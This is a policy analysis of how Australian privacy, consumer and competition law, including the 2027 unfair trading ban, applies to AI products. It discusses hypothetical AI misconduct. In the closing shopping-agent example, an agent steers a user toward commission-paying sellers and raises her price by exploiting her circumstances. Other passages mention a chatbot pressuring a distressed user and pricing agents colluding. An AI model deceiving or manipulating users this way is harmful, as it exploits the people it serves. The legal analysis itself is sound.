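Privacy law could not have replaced the guardrails entirely. It covers personal information, so it barely applies to an AI system that gives dangerous advice without using such information. The OAIC noted that the duty to disclose automated decisions covers only decisions about individuals, while the guardrails would have made government agencies more open about their other uses of high-risk AI.

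The second round of privacy reform matters more now that the government has dropped the guardrails. The draft includes the fair and reasonable test, one of two measures the OAIC had particularly hoped for. It omits the other, which would have required organisations to assess the effects on privacy before starting any high-risk activity, much as the guardrails would have required them to assess the risks of AI.

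### Giving rivals access to data

Competition policy can conflict with privacy law. A platform's store of user data can keep new firms out, so a regulator may want the platform to share it. In 2021 the ACCC recommended rules to address the data advantage of advertising technology firms, and it expects the digital competition regime to implement them. The platform codes it proposes could also address data-related barriers to entry more widely, but only where privacy impacts can be managed.

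If a large platform sold its users' posts and search histories to a start-up building an AI assistant, the sale would count as trading under the draft Bill. The platform would need each user's consent, and the sale would also have to be fair and reasonable. Both requirements would be hard to meet, because accepting take-it-or-leave-it terms would probably not count as consent, and people who wrote posts for their friends would not expect another company to train a model on them.

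The platform would face fewer obstacles if it trained its own assistant on the same data. Moving information within a company is a use, not a disclosure, so the rule on trading would not apply. The fair and reasonable test still would. Stricter privacy law could therefore widen the platform's lead over the start-up and give it a respectable reason for refusing to share.

A mandatory code could force the platform to share, but then many of the privacy protections might not apply. The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026) would exempt disclosures that Australian law requires or authorises from both the consent rule for trading and the fair and reasonable test. The Bill does not mention competition codes, but disclosures under a code that ordered access would probably be exempt. The start-up might also be exempt from the Act, as small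 businesses generally are. The Bill would remove that exemption from many small businesses that buy personal information, but not from those that merely receive it under legislation.

The ACCC's condition would then matter a great deal, because the code itself would have to protect users. It could require the start-up to follow the privacy principles, limit its use of the data and delete it afterwards. It could also require the data to be de-identified. That may work for statistics on which search results people click, but it is much harder for posts and conversations, since people can often be recognised from what they write.

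A safer approach would be to let users move their own data. The Bill does not treat a disclosure as trading if its purpose is to provide a service that the user has requested from the recipient. Someone switching to the start-up's assistant could therefore ask the platform to send their history. This would make switching easier, but the start-up would get data only from people who had already chosen it, which is probably too little to train a competitive model. A code could instead restrict how the platform reuses its own data. That would reduce the platform's advantage without giving anyone's personal information to another company, though it might make the platform's assistant worse.

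## What can the ACCC itself do about AI?

The ACCC cannot yet write binding codes for large platforms, because the digital competition regime is still a proposal. But it can already investigate any business it suspects of breaking the Competition and Consumer Act and take that business to court, whether or not AI is involved. According to the Australian Treasury (2026), the maximum penalty rose from A$10 million in 2022 to A$100 million per breach in 2026. Guirguis explains in *Significant changes for Australian competition and consumer laws* that the latest increase doubled both civil and criminal maximums.

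### Consumer law

Misleading conduct is probably the easiest AI harm for the ACCC to pursue, because the ACCC does not have to prove intent or carelessness. If a shop's chatbot invents a generous refund policy, the shop can be liable even if it acted honestly and reasonably. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) records an objection that this rule might deter small firms from using AI, since some systems are prone to making things up. Treasury kept the rule anyway, reasoning that businesses must make sure their technology is fit for purpose.

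The Federal Court has already applied the ban on misleading conduct to an algorithm. The hotel comparison site Trivago said it would help people find the cheapest rooms, but its ranking gave heavy weight to how much each booking site paid it. In 2022 the court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million.

Silence can also mislead if a customer would reasonably expect to be told the missing fact. Treasury gives the example of a retailer's chatbot that recommends appliances from the retailer's own range. The chatbot need not mention that another shop is cheaper. But if the retailer lets customers believe that the chatbot compares prices across all shops, leaving this out may break the law.

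The other parts of the ACL are harder to use against AI:

- The ban on unconscionable conduct covers behaviour far outside accepted commercial standards. A companion chatbot that pressed a distressed user to keep buying might qualify, but ordinary sharp selling would not.
- Consumer guarantees require goods to be of acceptable quality and services to show due care and skill. Buyers mostly have to enforce these rights themselves. Treasury is working on penalties for businesses that refuse a remedy, which would let the ACCC sue.
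- A court can strike down an unfair term in a standard contract and impose a penalty. Arts groups wanted the law to treat terms that grant rights to train AI on creators' work as automatically unfair. Treasury preferred to let courts judge each contract.
- The responsible minister can recall dangerous goods or set safety standards for them. No minister has yet ordered a recall over psychological harm. Safety standards cover goods and related services such as installation and repair, so they would probably not reach a chatbot sold purely as an online service.

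The government is adjusting some of these tools. The Australian Treasury's *Media releases* (2026) include plans for faster product recalls and for letting regulators issue infringement notices to big businesses over unfair contract terms.

Consumer law also protects small firms that buy AI, because its guarantees generally cover business purchases under A$100,000. A shop that pays A$1,000 a month for a chatbot is liable to customers the chatbot misleads, but it can seek a remedy from the supplier if the chatbot was not fit for purpose.

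### The Microsoft case

The ACCC's most prominent AI case is about how a company sold AI, rather than anything the AI did. In October 2025 the ACCC sued Microsoft over its Microsoft 365 subscriptions. Microsoft had added its assistant, Copilot, to the subscriptions and raised the annual price of a personal plan from A$109 to A$159 and that of a family plan from A$139 to A$179. The ACCC alleged that Microsoft told about 2.7 million Australians on automatic renewal that they could either accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Subscribers could also switch to a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but according to the ACCC they learned of it only once they had started to cancel.

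Microsoft apologised the following month and offered refunds to subscribers who moved to the Classic plan. No judgment in the ACCC's case appears to have been reported by early December 2026. In November, Carolino (2026) described a ruling in a different case, about a man's claim over three emails, in *Federal Court denies Australian Consumer Law claims against Microsoft*. In July, Britain's CMA opened its own investigation into the same sales practice the ACCC is challenging (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*).

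The Microsoft case shows why existing law can deal with many AI complaints. The ACCC only needs to show what Microsoft told its customers and what it left out, not how Copilot works. Proving why a model gave one person bad advice would be much harder.

### The gaps Treasury found

Treasury reported in October 2025, a year after it began consulting, that the law was generally well suited to AI. Andrew Leigh, the assistant minister for competition, said AI "should not feel like the wild west" (Australian Treasury, 2025).

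The main weakness was the old division between goods and services. A product must be one or the other, and the buyer's rights depend on which. For example, only goods come with guarantees about spare parts, and only their makers face the special liability for safety defects. In the ACCC's case against the games company Valve, the Federal Court held that downloaded software is a good, but some of the data supplied with it may not be. Few people buying an AI assistant could work out whether it is a good or a service.

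Treasury suggested adding suitable digital products to the definition of goods. It decided against creating a third category alongside goods and services, like Britain's "digital content", because this would create more room for legal disputes over how to classify a product. It also suggested clarifying who counts as a "manufacturer" when several firms contribute to an AI product.

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect did not exist when it supplied the product. This makes sense for a toaster, but a software update could make a robot vacuum cleaner dangerous two years after it left the factory safe. Treasury thought the defences might need technical changes where the manufacturer keeps some control over the product after the sale.

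Consumer advocates argued that buyers need software updates to keep products usable, and some participants proposed specific guarantees for updates and for compatibility with other products. Treasury considered these guarantees outside the scope of its review because they would affect all software. Others worried about chatbots that encourage self-harm. The Act's definition of personal injury excludes mental harm short of a recognised psychiatric illness. Treasury thought a court might still award compensation, but no court has ruled on this.

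The most troubling objection is about evidence. A customer who loses money because of an AI recommendation may need technical information to prove a claim, but the company holds that information and may treat it as a trade secret. Better definitions would not help this customer. The ACCC can demand documents in an investigation, but it cannot investigate every complaint.

### Competition law

A firm with substantial market power must not act in a way that has the purpose, effect or likely effect of substantially lessening competition. This could cover a cloud provider that ties its storage to its own AI model. The ACCC would have to define the market, prove the provider's power and show the harm to competition, probably against opposing expert witnesses. Epic Games began its Australian case over Apple's app store in 2020 and did not win a ruling on misuse of market power until August 2025.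 AI firms' market positions could change completely in that time.

How cartel law applies to algorithmic pricing depends on how the algorithm comes to set its prices. If two retailers agree to let software keep their prices in line, they have formed a cartel, just as if they had set the prices themselves. If both give confidential data to the same pricing service, the ACCC might be able to prove an understanding or a "concerted practice", a looser form of cooperation. But if each retailer's software learns to keep prices high by itself, as DP-REG warned in 2023, there may be no agreement or contact for the ACCC to prove.

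*ACCC urged to get new powers to tackle AI-driven price fixing* (Gosby, 2025) reports a proposal by policy researcher Alice Sharma for new powers against algorithmic collusion. Deciding what to ban is difficult because retailers have always watched each other's prices and may lawfully match them, so a ban on parallel pricing would catch ordinary shopkeepers. It might work better to let the ACCC inspect and test pricing systems in concentrated markets, and to penalise only firms that keep using software they know is suppressing competition.

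The ACCC's newest power is over mergers. Companies must notify it of acquisitions above certain thresholds and wait for approval. The system was voluntary from July 2025 and became mandatory on 1 January 2026. Gilbert + Tobin's *A year of structural change and rising enforcement* calls it the biggest rewrite of Australian merger law in 50 years. Under the original rules, a deal was automatically void if the company failed to notify the ACCC. Australian Competition Law, a legal information site, notes that Parliament has since replaced this rule with a court-supervised process for deciding whether to undo the deal.

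The merger law applies to purchases of shares or assets, so it would clearly cover a large platform buying an AI start-up if the deal exceeded the thresholds. It is less clear whether the law would cover a deal like Microsoft's with Inflection AI, which did not involve buying the company.

### The AI snapshot and the case for monitoring

The ACCC's *Recent developments in artificial intelligence* (December 2025) updates the Inquiry's AI chapter. It was the ACCC's first study of an emerging digital technology on its own initiative rather than at the government's direction.

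The most important addition was AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. By then OpenAI had launched a way to buy products inside ChatGPT, and Visa had a system for agents to deal securely with merchants. The ACCC warned that agents might learn to collude even if nobody intended it, and that small errors by one agent could compound as other agents acted on them. It also said its own investigators may lack evidence to put before a court if an AI application keeps no usable record of what it did.

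Treasury had found no evidence of a problem with how consumer law holds companies responsible for their AI. Two months later, the ACCC repeated this finding but thought that AI agents might require another look. It was also concerned about firms that exaggerate how much AI their products contain to charge more, which the existing ban on misleading claims already covers.

The market had also become more tightly connected. The ACCC expected Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to make A$627 billion in capital investments in 2025, not all of it for AI. OpenAI's deals with chip and cloud companies reportedly involved commitments of more than US$1 trillion. Some of these companies both invested in and bought from one another, so a regulator looking at any single contract might miss how much one firm depended on another.

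The snapshot relies on desktop research and the experience of foreign regulators, which is a practical argument for the monitoring power that the ACCC wants. During the Inquiry, the ACCC could compel companies to provide information simply to understand a market. In an ordinary investigation, it needs reason to believe that the information relates to a possible breach of the law, so it cannot easily demand the terms of a cloud contract to find out whether there is a problem. Merger filings provide some information, but only about deals that companies must notify.

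Compulsory powers would not guarantee better evidence. The ACCC had them throughout the Inquiry and still based most of its AI chapter on public sources. If it gets them back, it could usefully start by obtaining information outsiders cannot see, such as the exclusivity terms in AI partnerships and the fees Australian customers pay to leave a cloud provider. Treasury found that AI did not require specific changes to the ACCC's powers, but its review covered consumer law and did not consider how to monitor competition.

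### The ban on unfair trading practices

Businesses can influence customers unfairly without saying anything false. A website might hide the cancel button, add fees at the last step or wear people down with repeated prompts. The ACCC had argued for years that existing law did not deal with these practices properly, and the government credited its advocacy when it announced legislation on 1 April 2026 (Australian Treasury, 2026).

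The new ban covers conduct that unreasonably manipulates consumers or distorts their decisions. Under the test Treasury consulted on in 2024, the conduct would also have to cause, or be likely to cause, material detriment. *New unfair trading laws coming next year* (Katdare, Tang and Jones, 2026) explains that the February draft targeted three practices: "dark patterns" (designs that trick or pressure users), "drip pricing" (fees revealed bit by bit) and subscription traps.

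The ban starts on 1 July 2027. Parliament had probably passed it by early July 2026, when *Subscription traps and hidden fees will be banned in Australia* (Gupta, 2026) reported it as settled. The government was then consulting on whether to extend it to small businesses and franchisees.

The ban should make cases about hidden choices easier. If a company hides a cheaper plan in its cancellation process, the ACCC could challenge the design itself without having to show that the company created a false impression.

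The word "unreasonably" will be hard to apply to AI, because good salespeople also adapt their pitch to the customer and it is hard to say when personalised persuasion becomes manipulation. The ACCC can show a court a screenshot of a conventional dark pattern, which looks the same to everyone, but an AI system could choose different words for each person and change them from day to day. To prove a pattern of conduct, the ACCC would need the system's records or a large set of test conversations. The ban's broad wording lets it cover tactics that nobody has invented yet, but businesses will have to wait for court decisions to learn its limits.

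### The digital competition regime

The regime would let the government set rules for a platform before it harms competition. In Treasury's December 2024 proposal, the ACCC would investigate whether a company held a critical position in a particular service, and a minister would decide whether to designate it. The minister might designate Google for its app store, for example, but not for its cloud business. Broad obligations in the legislation would deal with problems such as self-preferencing, tying and barriers to switching. More detailed rules would apply to each type of service, starting with app stores and advertising technology.

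Supporters can point out that court cases take years. A rival that needs immediate access to customers gains little from winning damages after it has closed. Clear rules could also help the designated company, which would know in advance what it may do.

The case against such rules is that regulators may ban arrangements that benefit customers. An assistant built into a phone can be more useful than a separate app, and giving rivals the same access takes engineering work and may create security risks. Apple delayed some AI features in the European Union in 2024 and blamed similar rules there. Its explanation was self-interested, but European customers did wait longer.

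The argument for codes is stronger for app stores than for AI. The ACCC studied app stores in detail and found problems, but said it needed more analysis before judging competition in generative AI. A code for app stores could still help AI firms by stopping a phone maker from giving its own assistant access that it denies to others. Rules for cloud services or AI models would need a separate investigation and designation.

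The regime does not seem close. In December 2025 the ACCC was still urging the government to act on its commitment, and none of the headlines of Leigh's media releases from the second half of 2026 mentions the regime.

The government has given the wider subject some attention. Leigh (2024) discussed it in *Competition and Artificial Intelligence* more than a year before the ACCC released its final report. In November 2026 the Singaporean newspaper Tamil Murasu reported on an Australian consultation about updating competition law for AI. Consultation is an early step, and the ban on unfair trading practices took well over a year to get from consultation to a bill.

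### An example: the shopping agent

Suppose a company offers a free AI agent that buys things for people. It takes commissions from some sellers and sets the final price itself. A woman asks it for the cheapest suitable washing machine. One seller offers a machine for A$820, but the agent recommends the same model at A$900 from a seller that pays commission. It then raises the price to A$960 because her messages show that her old machine has broken and she has a new baby.

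| What the agent does | Law today | From 1 July 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promises the cheapest offer but favours sellers who pay | Misleading conduct | Misleading conduct |
| Makes no promise and does not mention the commissions | Misleading only if she would reasonably expect to be told | The unfair trading ban might also apply |
| Admits to the commissions but plays on her worry to rush the sale | Unconscionable conduct, in an extreme case | The unfair trading ban probably applies |
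| Charges her more because of what it knows about her | No general ban on the price; privacy law limits the use of her data | The unfair trading ban might apply if the method is manipulative |
| Learns, without contact, to match a rival agent's high prices | Probably none | Probably none |

The first act is close to the Trivago case, and the company could not excuse itself by saying the AI chose the seller. British consumer law is similar. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK in November 2026, the CMA (2026) said the usual rules apply to such products, including the duty not to leave out key information.

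The personalised price is the hardest part. Shops may generally charge different people different prices, and many customers like student discounts. The agent would mislead her if it said that everyone pays A$960. If it said nothing, the ACCC would have to argue that she reasonably expected a standard price or, from July 2027, that the agent had manipulated her. The manipulation argument is uncertain because a high price may take advantage of her situation without distorting her decision. A rule requiring companies to disclose personalised prices would be simpler to enforce and would at least prompt her to look elsewhere.

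Two other laws are unlikely to help her. The ban on misuse of market power would matter only if the company were powerful enough for its treatment of sellers to reduce competition substantially. The new digital duty of care covers AI chatbots, but McGuirk (2026) reports in *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* that its standards are about seriously harmful material and conduct, which probably does not include overcharging her A$140 for a washing machine.
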